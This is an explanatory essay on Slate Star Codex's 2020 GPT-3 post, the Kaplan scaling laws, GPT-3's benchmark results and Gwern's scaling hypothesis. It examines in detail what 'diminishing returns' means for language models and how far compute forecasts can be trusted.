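# Slate Star Codex on GPT-3: the 2020 argument that larger language models would keep improving

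## GPT-3 and the meaning of returns to scale

Slate Star Codex was a blog about science, medicine, philosophy, politics and futurism. Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, started it in 2013 under the pen name Scott Alexander, and since 2021 he has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten. On 10 June 2020 he published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post", about a language model that OpenAI had presented in a paper the month before. He opened by describing GPT-3 as its predecessor GPT-2 with no revolutionary advances: "It's just much bigger" (quoted in the notes to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post*, 2020).

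He added that he was not an expert and was collecting questions from others, chiefly Gwern and nostalgebraist, two pseudonymous writers who had both worked a lot with GPT-2 and who disagreed strongly about what GPT-3 implied. Much of the argument is about how much a model improves when a developer makes it bigger. The answer depends on what exactly OpenAI enlarged and how researchers measured the effect.

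### What OpenAI enlarged

A language model is a neural network that estimates which token comes next in a text, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of being next. It computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm runs the network over billions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

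Researchers score a model by its loss on text they have held back from training. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms. A loss of 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the right token typically got a probability of about 10 per cent, and a loss of zero would mean it always got 100 per cent. Some accounts, including an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, use bits per word, a closely related measure, and lower is better in both units.

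GPT-2 came out in February 2019. OpenAI trained it "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), but it could also answer questions about a document. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it scored 55 on CoQA, a reading comprehension test, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's 127,000 or so training examples.

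GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Networks of this type are stacks of layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of numbers of a fixed length, called the width. GPT-3 has twice as many layers as the largest GPT-2 (96 against 48) and is nearly eight times as wide (12,288 against 1,600). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count as roughly 12 × layers × width², which comes to about 1.5 billion for GPT-2 and 174 billion for GPT-3.

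Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 and its dataset were both about two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-2 and its dataset. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filtered from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping the pages that most resembled curated text. They added a larger version of GPT-2's web collection, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. They sampled the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia about three times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

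Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in training, about six per parameter per token. For 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine doing 10¹⁵ a second completes in a day. Brown and colleagues do not list GPT-2's compute. The model closest to it in size that they do list is a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which took 27.5 petaflop/s-days, so the full model took about 130 times as much.

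Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture and name one exception, in the attention step, where the network works out which earlier tokens matter for the present one. GPT-3 alternates layers that compare a token with all the earlier ones and layers that compare it with only some of them, mostly its neighbours. They also left out several recent inventions in language modelling, partly to keep a very large system simple, though they thought adding them would very likely improve GPT-3's results. So Alexander's "just much bigger" is fair to the paper, but the similarity to GPT-2 reflects OpenAI's choice as much as a shortage of ideas.

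OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same mixture of text for the same 300 billion tokens, so the differences among them come from size and the compute that goes with it. Comparing only GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have mixed the effect of size with the effect of different text. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Brown and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether scaling would keep improving performance for another two orders of magnitude. Earlier work had found that loss followed a smooth curve as models grew. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether that curve would continue, and whether performance on language tasks would improve as loss fell.

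### Prompts in place of training

In 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means changing its parameters through further training on thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and wrote the task into its input, in three settings. A zero-shot test supplies only a plain-language instruction. A one-shot test adds one worked example, and a few-shot test adds as many as fit within GPT-3's input limit of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100.

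LAMBADA is a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. A few-shot prompt for it opens with solved lines, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The final line has no answer: "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →". GPT-3 continues the text, as it does with any prompt, and whatever it writes after the arrow counts as its answer. Without the solved lines, nothing shows that the passage must end with exactly one more word, so a language model spreads probability over longer continuations that are also good English.

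GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent on LAMBADA with no examples, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with several. Including several examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent but raised GPT-3's by 10. The paper's main new finding, as its title suggests, was that larger models benefit more from the same prompt.

It is harder to tell whether a model *learns* from such examples or only recognises a task it has met before, and Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave the question open. In one of the tests they built to probe it, the model had to recover a word after a random symbol or space was inserted between every two letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one and 67 per cent with many. These results favour learning, because such an artificial task is unlikely to occur much in ordinary text, though the researchers could not confirm that it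 was absent from the training data.

### The scaling laws

The smooth curve that OpenAI set out to extend came from Kaplan and colleagues, who published in January 2020. They worked at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, several of them also wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Brown and colleagues credit Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant model would show continued gains. They trained a large number of networks of GPT-2's general type, varying the size, the amount of text and the compute, and fitted a formula to the loss in each case. All three formulas are power laws. For parameters it reads

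L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and the exponent gives the slope. The last two columns of the table below are arithmetic from the exponents.

| What grows | Exponent | Range measured | Loss after doubling | Loss after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | 5% lower | 16% lower |
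| Data | 0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 6% lower | 20% lower |
| Compute | 0.050 | eight orders of magnitude | 3% lower | 11% lower |

Each formula holds only while the other ingredients are not in short supply. If a model grows but its dataset doesn't, it soon stops improving. The compute formula assumes that the developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text, even though data has the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same number of tokens, so it needs less text to reach a given loss. GPT-3, a very large model trained on a comparatively modest 300 billion tokens, followed this advice. In 2022, other researchers corrected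 the advice in favour of more data.

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory of why loss should follow a power law, and they wrote that without one it is difficult to know when to trust the fits. They also knew that loss must eventually level off above zero, because human text is partly unpredictable. They saw no sign of this in their data, but their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

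GPT-3 tested the power law on a model more than a hundred times larger than any in the original fit. Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of their eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and found that it followed the power law for two more orders of magnitude of compute with "only a slight (if any) departure".

### Three things that "returns" can mean

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in one section that "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale" and, a few paragraphs on, that larger models will continue to perform better. Both statements are right. To see how, put their constants into the compute formula, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.05, with C in petaflop/s-days:

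| Compute | Loss (nats) | Typical probability of the right token | Cut in loss from the row above | Cut in nats per added petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% | | |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% | 11% | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% | 11% | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% | 11% | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 19% | 11% | 0.000023 |

The proportions are the useful part of the table, because the absolute losses depend on the particular text and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used. The bottom row is roughly where their formulas conflict.

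The fourth column gives the **return per multiplication of compute**, which is small and constant. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, however large the model already is, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the returns as diminishing because each doubling of model or dataset size lowers loss by only a few per cent, but a return of a few per cent on every doubling is low and constant.

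The last column shows the return per added unit of compute. In each row, one more petaflop/s-day yields about one-eleventh as much as in the row above. If the price of an operation is fixed, the return per dollar falls at the same rate. A laboratory that multiplies its budget by ten every few years will see steady progress on the curve, while one that adds the same sum each year will see progress fade. Cheaper hardware slows the decline per dollar but not the decline per operation.

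A constant return each time scale is multiplied by the same factor is also a shrinking return per added unit, so anyone who argues from "diminishing returns" has to say which measure they mean. The fourth column matters to someone who expects compute to keep multiplying, and the last matters to someone who doubts that anyone will pay for the next factor of ten.

The table does not show the **return in useful ability**. The formula does not tell us what a user would notice when the probability of the right token rises from 15 to 19 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues treated this as an open question. They quoted the phrase "more is different" and compared loss to the size of an economy, whose steady growth does not reveal the particular inventions behind it. They also briefly noted that some of the loss is irreducible, because the text itself is uncertain, which is a second reason for caution.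 If the floor were 1.5 nats, a figure used here only for illustration, the step from 1.88 to 1.68 would remove more than half of the reducible loss, although total loss would fall by only 11 per cent.

The eight GPT-3 models had uneven test results. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, scores climbed smoothly with size. On ANLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, every model below the largest scored about 33 per cent, the same as guessing, and GPT-3 itself reached 40 on the hardest round. None of the eight could spell a word backwards. Brown and colleagues also asked people in the United States to tell real short news articles from generated ones. The participants' accuracy fell from 76 per cent for the smallest model to 52 for the largest, where guessing gives 50, so the test could measure little further improvement.

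Shortly before GPT-3, other researchers had noted that doubling model size, from about 8 billion to 17 billion parameters, had improved the best score on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5 per cent. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the 17-billion-parameter model's score of 68.0 by eight points zero-shot, with about ten times as many parameters. That is more than two points per doubling, a better return than the one that had discouraged the critics, though the two models also differed in their training text. Some of the test's passages had leaked into GPT-3's training data, but its score on a cleaned version of the test was within half a point of the original.

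The series also has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, where the most dramatic changes occur, including the leap in arithmetic. A score that is poor at 13 billion parameters and good at 175 billion may have jumped suddenly or climbed steadily in between.

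## What Slate Star Codex argued in June 2020

Alexander told readers to expect "a kind of incoherent post", because he didn't know enough to settle the disagreement between Gwern and nostalgebraist. He hoped the post would prompt better comments. He broadly trusted both writers. Gwern had got GPT-2 to write poetry, compose music and, to a limited extent, play chess. Nostalgebraist ran a Tumblr whose posts came from a copy of GPT-2 trained on nostalgebraist's own Tumblr writing.

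There is still an argument under the disclaimers, and it goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-3 contains no revolutionary advance on GPT-2. It is the same kind of network, made much bigger.
2. OpenAI built it to find out how networks of this kind behave as they grow.
3. So whatever GPT-3 does better than GPT-2, it does better because it is bigger.
4. Nobody needs a new idea to build a model that is bigger still.
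5. Two well-informed people disagree about whether the gains from size will continue.
6. Therefore nobody can yet rule out that enlargement alone will produce far more capable systems.

Alexander makes the statements about GPT-3's design, OpenAI's aim and the disagreement in the opening of the post, which the notes to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast quote word for word. The steps connecting those statements are reconstructed from what the opening suggests, and he may have put them differently later in the post.

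OpenAI's eight-model series is the best support for the claim that size explains the improvement, and is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-2. Few people disputed that GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2. In late May, under a heading about GPT-3's "mundanity", nostalgebraist (2020) called it "just a bigger GPT-2" and meant this as a reason to be less impressed. Gwern was more impressed for the same reason, since OpenAI had achieved the improvement without a new invention. They disagreed about how much the improvement mattered and how far it would go.

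### What GPT-3 could do that smaller models could not

Alexander first compared samples of writing, beginning with GPT-2's attempt at an article, to give readers "a quick gestalt impression" of the difference. Samples are vivid, but because someone has to choose them, the measurements in the GPT-3 paper bear more directly on the argument, and the most striking of these were in arithmetic.

Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems of each type and gave them to the models in plain language, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", after some solved examples. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, got fewer than 20 per cent of two-digit additions right. The table gives the results for the two largest.

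| Digits in each number | 13 billion parameters, either operation | 175 billion, addition | 175 billion, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 50% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | under 10% | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | under 10% | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | under 10% | 9% | 10% |

GPT-3 might have already seen the answers in its training text. Brown and colleagues searched that text for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would miss sums worded differently, such as a diet plan that adds up calories. Brown and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was calculating rather than looking up answers in a table. This is weak evidence, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also fail to carry.

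The scores themselves are better evidence. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a model that never carried could get at most 55 per cent of random two-digit additions right, and at most about 30 per cent of three-digit ones (0.55 × 0.55). GPT-3 got 100 per cent of the two-digit additions and 80 per cent of the three-digit ones right, so it usually carried, whatever its method. The sharp drop in its scores at four and five digits is evidence against its having understood the method, because a person who understands it can add longer numbers with only a few more mistakes.

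For the scaling argument, the jump between the two largest models matters more than the top score. Compute rose about 13-fold from the 13-billion-parameter model to the full GPT-3, which by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues should have cut the loss by about 12 per cent. Over the same step, accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10 per cent to 80. Part of this jump comes from the scoring, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If an answer has three digits and the model's errors on them are independent, a model that gets each digit right 45 per cent of the time scores 9 per cent, and one that gets each right 93 per cent of the time scores 80. Gains in accuracy per digit therefore barely show in the score until that accuracy is already high. Scoring doesn't explain the whole jump, though, since accuracy per digit must still have about doubled.

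Arithmetic was also unusual in how its scores rose with model size. Brown and colleagues plotted average scores on 42 benchmarks against model size, but warned that the average was not a rigorous benchmark. Gwern (2020), in *May 2020 News*, captioned this graph "roughly log-scaling", which means that each time size is multiplied by the same factor, the score rises by about the same number of points. The essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots GPT-3's results by type of task. Most types fall on a reasonably straight line against the logarithm of size, with arithmetic, unscrambling words and the inference test ANLI as the main exceptions. The essay attributes some of this regularity to selection, because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models.

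GPT-3's results on 374 analogy questions, of the kind used in the SAT until 2005, fit the steadier pattern. Given several examples, GPT-3 answered 65 per cent correctly, an improvement of more than 10 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter model. American college applicants averaged 57 per cent, and guessing would give 20 per cent. These results are a better example than the arithmetic of a solid gain from making a model ten times bigger.

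The news-article test measured the kind of improvement that Alexander illustrated with samples. Brown and colleagues gave each model three news stories as examples, then the headline and subheading of a new one, and had it write the article. About 80 people then read a mixture of real and generated stories, each around 200 words long, and rated how likely it was that a human had written each. They correctly identified control articles from a deliberately bad model 86 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 76 per cent for the smallest model to 52 per cent for GPT-3, but it did not fall strictly in order of size across the six models in between, where it ranged from 55 to 68 per cent.

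People mostly could not tell GPT-3's articles from real ones, but there were exceptions. The easiest to spot was a story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix arriving at an awards ceremony with a paper bag over his head that read "I am a shape-shifter". The test measures whether readers take a short text as genuine when they can't check it. An article can pass and still be entirely false, so the result is better evidence about fluency than about knowledge or reasoning.

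### Ten cases and a steep curve

By the spring of 2020, people had just watched US coronavirus cases grow from a handful to a very large number. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, published on Slate Star Codex that April, Alexander recalled people saying early on that there was no reason to panic because the United States had only ten cases. He compared this to not worrying about an asteroid because it was still several weeks away. On 27 March, Michigan Public's *U.S. Tops 100,000 Coronavirus Cases, Testing Kits, Equipment Still In Short Supply* (2020) reported 101,657 cases, double the count three days earlier. Growing from ten cases to that number takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 40 days at the late-March pace.

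The same reasoning extends naturally to language models. The 13-billion-parameter model scored below 10 per cent on three-digit sums, and a person judging by that score would have concluded that such systems can't add. The next model in the series scored 80 per cent. In both cases the trend is a better guide than the present level, and this much of the analogy is sound.

The two curves have different shapes, however. A quantity grows exponentially if it changes at a rate proportional to its current size, as a mathematician explains in The Conversation's *Coronavirus cases are growing exponentially*. With I for the number of infections and r for the growth rate:

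dI/dt = r × I

For a language model, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues makes the loss L fall with compute C at the rate

dL/dC = −0.05 × L / C

Under a scaling law, the gain from another unit of compute is inversely proportional to the compute already used, whereas more infections make the next infection come sooner. Perhaps people compare the two because both curves become straight lines on logarithmic paper, but an epidemic's line is plotted against time and a scaling law's against the logarithm of compute. Even a laboratory that multiplied its compute by ten every year would see only steady progress, not the accelerating growth of an outbreak.

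Language models also differ from epidemics in that they grow only if somebody pays for larger ones, while infections spread on their own unless people spend money and effort to stop them. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost $4.6 million on the cheapest GPU cloud service then available. At the same price per operation, a model with a hundred times the compute would cost $460 million, and another hundredfold step would cost $46 billion. Each step would cut the loss by about 21 per cent. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), a repost of an essay from that July, treats the next hundredfold step, at $1 billion or more, as affordable for the large technology companies, provided their executives start to regard language models as a source of profit rather than a research curiosity.

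Someone who expected the epidemic to die out in February 2020 had to explain what would stop it, whereas someone who expects models to keep scaling has to explain who will pay for it. The two cases become more alike if better models earn the money to train their successors, because growth then partly sustains itself, as infection does. GPT-3 was a few weeks old when Alexander wrote, and nobody had yet shown that it could earn anything on that scale.

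Epidemic curves also bend, sometimes early. Alexander's April post cites Ebola in 2014, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that there could be a million cases by the end of the year. The total was about 30,000. Epidemics slow down because people change their behaviour or because the virus runs out of people to infect. A scaling curve can bend for other reasons, such as a shortage of text or the irreducible part of the loss, and a straight line on a graph does not show either in advance.

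Finally, a case count measures what people care about, since a hundred times as many cases means about a hundred times as many sick people. No such rule connects a 21 per cent fall in loss to anything a user would notice, which is why the argument depends so heavily on the arithmetic and news-article results.

### Warning or forecast

The April post is the best guide to how Alexander thought about such questions that spring. He objected to the habit of treating an unproven danger as no danger, and argued that a 10 or 20 per cent chance of catastrophe was enough to justify quarantine and social distancing. He did not blame the press and the experts for failing to predict the pandemic, since he thought prediction was hard and good forecasters had failed too. On 20 February, Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters", a group picked for their record of accurate predictions, gave only a 3 per cent chance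 of more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the count did pass 200,000 by then.

He illustrated the point with his own survey about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, put the chance of success at 12 per cent. A control group with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 per cent, so the two groups acted differently despite holding almost the same belief.

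The GPT-3 post is at most a conditional warning. A forecast would give a date and a probability for larger models continuing to improve. The post's opening gives neither, and it leaves the question of what GPT-3 implies to two people who answer it differently. The opening does imply that if the gains continue, nothing else has to be discovered first. A reader can accept this and still think the gains are unlikely to continue.

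The argument falls short of the standard Alexander set in April, when he insisted that journalists who reported expert opinion should ask the experts how confident they were, in per cent. Whether a conditional warning deserves action depends on how likely the condition is, and "two smart people disagree" is compatible with almost any probability between 5 and 95 per cent. His disclaimers are honest, but they don't give readers that probability.

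Alexander later wrote that nothing so far had disproved the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging simple networks is enough to reach general intelligence, and that much of the evidence supported it. These passages appear to come from a 2022 post and are included in *GPT-4*, a wiki page on his second blog. He still mainly criticized other people's certainty. He granted that large language models were bad at reasoning, but asked how critics could be so sure that the next ones would be too. This resembles his complaint about the ten coronavirus cases, except that he now had a view about which way the evidence pointed.

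The label "undiminished returns" only partly fits the 2020 post. It is accurate for the return on each multiplication of compute, but not on each added unit. Gains in useful ability varied by task, from a leap in addition to almost no progress on ANLI. The label also makes an open question sound like a finding. Alexander saw that returns had not yet diminished with each multiplication of size, and asked what would follow if they never did.

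## Gwern's case that scaling would continue

Gwern expected far more from the next models than the other writer Alexander relied on did. He gave his reasons in his May 2020 newsletter and later moved them to a separate essay, Branwen (2020), *The scaling hypothesis*. Bibliographies date the essay to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but he has revised it since, and some passages mention events of that autumn and later. Only the section's old heading remains in the newsletter, "On GPT-3: Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory", so meta-learning and scaling were central from the start, though his original wording may have differed.

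Gwern began by admitting that GPT-3 had surprised him. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters. He had taken the results of earlier large models, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, as a sign that the scaling curves were starting to bend, which would have made it hard to justify going much past 100 billion. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and its loss still matched the predicted line. Gwern was referring to the return on each multiplication of compute, not on each added dollar.

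### Learning from the prompt

Gwern thought the more important result was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. He called this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The network wasn't designed to have this ability. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he took it as an example of the more general "blessings of scale", meaning that problems small networks can't overcome tend to disappear when the network, the data and the compute are all large enough.

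Most of his other examples come from outside language. In CoinRun, a video game for testing learning programs, agents trained on hundreds of levels mastered those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, had found that systems with memory developed meta-learning when they learned a series of related tasks, whatever their architecture, and said "it's something that just happens".

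Gwern's tentative explanation is that a large network contains a huge number of possible smaller models, and training favours whichever predicts the data using the least capacity. His example is addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for adding would take up, so it memorises sums at first. But the web contains too many sums to store. After enough training, the procedure becomes the more compact way to predict them, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Meta-learning would arise in the same way, when the text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general method of working out the task takes less space than a separate method for each.

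This would explain the jump in arithmetic between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Gwern attributed GPT-3's sharp drop in accuracy on longer sums largely to the way OpenAI split text into tokens. Writing the numbers with commas markedly improved its five-digit addition, so the published scores understate what it could do.

Meta-learning is suggestive evidence for further scaling, but weaker than the loss curve. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks or recognised old ones. Gwern also gave an explanation only after the result, writing that GPT-2 "apparently" was too small or shallow for meta-learning, or perhaps had not trained for long enough. Either could be true, but nobody could have used them in 2019 to work out how big a model had to be.

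### Why the last improvements might matter most

Someone who sees loss falling by a few per cent per doubling may conclude that there is little left to gain. Gwern's reply was that small improvements in loss become more valuable as loss falls. He illustrated this with the loss per character of text, in bits, using rough figures from his experience with smaller networks:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned by then |
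|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1–2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Human performance |

In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" loses one bit compared with a model that always gets it right. Spread over the sentence's roughly 70 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, although no human reader would miss the mistake. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead affects the average even less, by Gwern's estimate less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. So the remaining gap in bits per character between a good model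 and a person could contain most of what we call reasoning.

Gwern had never found this argument convincing on its own, and compared it to a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but nothing guarantees that training will reach that loss. The signal from reasoning might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists. The model might also keep lowering its loss by memorising facts, which account for part of the last fraction of a bit too. He changed his mind because GPT-3 had got as far as it did with an ordinary architecture and a few million dollars.

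He concluded that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. He called this the strong scaling hypothesis. Nostalgebraist's later essay *larger language models may disappoint you* attributed roughly this argument to Gwern and others, and started it from the same first step, that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. That step has by far the best evidence. The step from lower loss to general intelligence rests on the explanation above and on the abilities GPT-3 happened to show.

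### Cheap by the standards of big science

Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train. That was expensive for machine learning, but the training run used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1946, or about $28 billion in today's money, and the Large Hadron Collider cost more than $9 billion. If the price of compute stayed the same, training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would cost less than 2 per cent as much as the Manhattan Project.

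Gwern also expected prices to fall. OpenAI had retrained its system for the video game Dota 2 from scratch after working out how to build it, and the new version took 20 per cent of the training and beat the original in 98 per cent of games. A trained model uses a few cents of electricity per 100 pages and can replace many specialised ones. He thought trillions of parameters were within reach for $10 million to $100 million and, "eyeballing the graphs", that models would solve a common-sense test called WinoGrande by 10 trillion parameters. He believed the obstacle was a lack of conviction, including at Google and DeepMind, rather than a lack of money.

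The comparison shows that governments and large companies could afford the next steps, but it does not show what they would get for the money. Gwern asked what a model with another 100 to 1,000 times the compute would learn, and answered that he did not know and knew of no one who did.

Gwern estimated that the next thousandfold step would lower the loss from GPT-3's 1.73 to 1.24, a fall of almost 30 per cent. He thought this smaller than the previous gain, because by his figures GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss from 3.3. But the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats is 2.3, so GPT-3 had lowered it by about 25 per cent, slightly less than the fall he estimated for the next step.

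### From GPT-3's error to human error

In a footnote written before mid-2021, Gwern tried to estimate in four steps how much compute would close the gap with people. He said he was about to "irresponsibly extrapolate".

1. He looked for a test with scores for both people and models, and the best he could find was LAMBADA, the last-word test. It gives results as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, and GPT-3 scored 3.0 with no examples and 1.92 with several. OpenAI had put people at 1 to 2, without giving a source. He concluded that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human.
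2. He applied the same ratio to general web text. GPT-3's loss there is 1.73, so he took human loss to be about 0.86.
3. He put 0.86 into the curve fitted to the GPT-3 models and solved for x, the multiple of GPT-3's compute:

   2.57 × (3,640 × x)^−0.048 = 0.86, which gives x ≈ 2.2 million

4. He turned this into dates. If the compute in the largest AI projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would take 22 doublings, or a little over six years, ending in 2027. If instead the cost of a given level of performance halved every 16 months, the bill would fall from about $10 trillion in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2038.

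Gwern didn't endorse the 2027 forecast. He noted that most people expected the compute trend to break down soon, and that forecasts like this one were a good reason to expect a breakdown.

The calculation assumes that the power law holds for six more orders of magnitude of compute, with no floor from the unpredictable part of text. Even if it does, the answer depends enormously on the ratio in step 1, for which the evidence is an unsourced range on a single test. The exponent is so small that modest changes in the ratio become huge changes in compute:

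| GPT-3's loss as a multiple of human loss | Compute needed, as a multiple of GPT-3's | Cost at GPT-3's price of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 4,700 | $23 billion |
| 2 | About 2 million | $9 trillion |
| 3 | About 9 billion | $44,000 trillion |

Step 2 also applies the ratio of two to loss, although that ratio came from perplexities. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so halving one does not halve the other. Halving GPT-3's perplexity on web text would mean a loss of about 1.04, which on the same curve takes about 40,000 times the compute rather than 2.2 million times.

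From GPT-2 to GPT-3, loss on LAMBADA nearly halved, from 2.15 nats (a perplexity of 8.6) to 1.10 (a perplexity of 3.0), while loss on general text fell by about a quarter. On tests like LAMBADA, the gap between models and humans should therefore close sooner than Gwern's figure implies. The human scores are inflated, however, because the test includes only passages on which human readers had agreed.

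The 16-month figure comes from a study that Gwern had listed in the May newsletter. It found that matching the image-recognition network AlexNet now took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. The study counted operations on an image task, not the price of language models, and Gwern used it as if it also covered cheaper hardware. I would not rely on either 2027 or 2038. The calculation is still useful because it shows that human-level prediction was out of reach in 2020 at any plausible budget, but that the gap was finite and possibly much smaller than it looked.

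A model that predicts text as well as people do doesn't necessarily match them at everything else they do with text. It could predict text better than people by remembering more names and phrases than any person, while still reasoning worse.

### The record of failed forecasts

The last part of Gwern's case is about whose past predictions had been right. He wrote that from 2014 through 2016, respected researchers had explained why deep learning was overhyped and why brute force could not work, and that they had been wrong and few had said so. He contrasted them with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who predicted in 1998 that computers to rival a human would become affordable in the 2020s, with machines in the lizard-to-mouse range in the 2010s. He also quoted Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, who recalled people saying that existing reinforcement learning methods had no chance at Dota 2, before those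 methods worked at scale.

He then challenged anyone still certain that general AI was decades away to say whether they had predicted in writing what GPT-3 could do, and what specific result would change their minds.

Judging a forecasting record like this requires forecasts made in advance, with dates and thresholds, from both optimists and sceptics. Gwern instead named a handful of people who turned out to be right and described the rest as a group, mostly without quoting them, so we can't tell how many forecasts on either side failed. Moravec's forecast was mainly about the price of hardware and left open what software would do with it.

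Failed attempts at scaling barely appear either, and Gwern's treatment of them makes them hard to count as evidence. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, remembered building a neural network as a graduate student around 1981, after a talk by Geoffrey Hinton. It ran for two days on its first real problem without success, and the students gave up. Gwern calculated that the whole attempt took less computation than a 2020 graphics chip does in a millisecond. That is a good reason not to count the 1981 failure against neural networks. But if every failure below some unknown size is explained by the network being too small, no failure can count against the hypothesis until someone specifies that size.

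Gwern made a similar allowance for tests, arguing that a sample of a model's text can show the presence of knowledge but not its absence. This is true of any single prompt, but the argument also makes disappointing results easy to explain away.

The sceptics' mistakes show that confident claims about imminent limits deserved less trust than people gave them, but that is a narrower claim than the scaling hypothesis. The critics would have been just as wrong by 2020 whether the trend was going to continue forever or bend at a hundred times GPT-3's size. The optimists had not predicted abilities either. When Gwern asked whether anyone had forecast quantitatively that this would happen where it did, his answer was "Not that I know of." OpenAI's researchers had successfully forecast the loss, and that is the record that should carry weight.

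### His review two years later

In May 2022 Gwern reviewed his own argument in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* and concluded that it held up. Scaling had continued, performance had kept improving along the same curves, and larger models kept showing what he called the "blessings of scale". Several organisations had trained models like GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google Brain now gave scaling priority. Gwern had once been very interested in using compute to search automatically for better architectures, but he now considered that work a waste compared with enlarging a standard model. The review was a set of quick notes for Reddit with no new measurements. It is better evidence that the field had adopted his strategy than that the strategy leads to general intelligence.

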